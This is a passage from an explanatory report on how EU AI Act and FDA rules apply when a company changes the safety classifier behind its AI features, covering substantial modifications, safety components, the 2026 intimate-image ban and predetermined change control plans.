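The EU's rule applies to high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants. Schnurr explains that a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of one that may affect compliance.

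None of the company's four features is high-risk as described here, so the rule does not apply to their shared classifier. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems also lack an assessed baseline against which to compare a change. The rule would apply to the classifier if the company sold its document search tool for screening job applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so the company probably could not exempt the classifier by calling it a separate product.

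The Act does not yet settle whether a new threshold counts as a substantial modification, but *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to write guidelines on this. In a paper for a Brussels think tank, Schnurr proposes that official guidance list changes to output filters, guardrails and safety thresholds among those that may alter a system's risk. Members of the think tank, including Apple and Microsoft, gave the paper support or input. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

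The same regulation revised the definition of a "safety component", which now includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Many output-safety classifiers fit that description. But a safety component counts as high-risk only in certain settings, such as critical infrastructure or regulated products that an outside body must assess. None of the company's four features is used in these settings.

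Since 2 December 2026, the regulation has also prohibited providers from offering AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the regulation, these safeguards can include content classification and filtering, but they must suit "the specific AI system" and demonstrably reduce the risk in each case. A provider that adds an image generator would therefore find it hard to rely on a classifier's results from another feature. This matters much less for the provider's text features, because the ban on intimate material covers images, video, audio and similar media.

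Testing such a safeguard involves the material that the law forbids. The regulation allows red teaming and evaluation where national law provides a defence for them, so the testing a provider may do depends on the country.

#### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

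The guidance applies only to medical devices, so it doesn't cover a classifier in a chat assistant or a story writer. The maker of a medical device with a generative feature could seek to include updates to that feature's safety classifier in the plan. The EU has a similar but narrower rule. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider set out in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

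Any company could adopt the same method voluntarily, and it would prevent a team from choosing a lenient pass mark after seeing the results. The story writer's plan might allow new weights to go live only if they show no clear loss on any kind of harm in the stored stories. Adding illustrations would be outside that plan and would need a full test.
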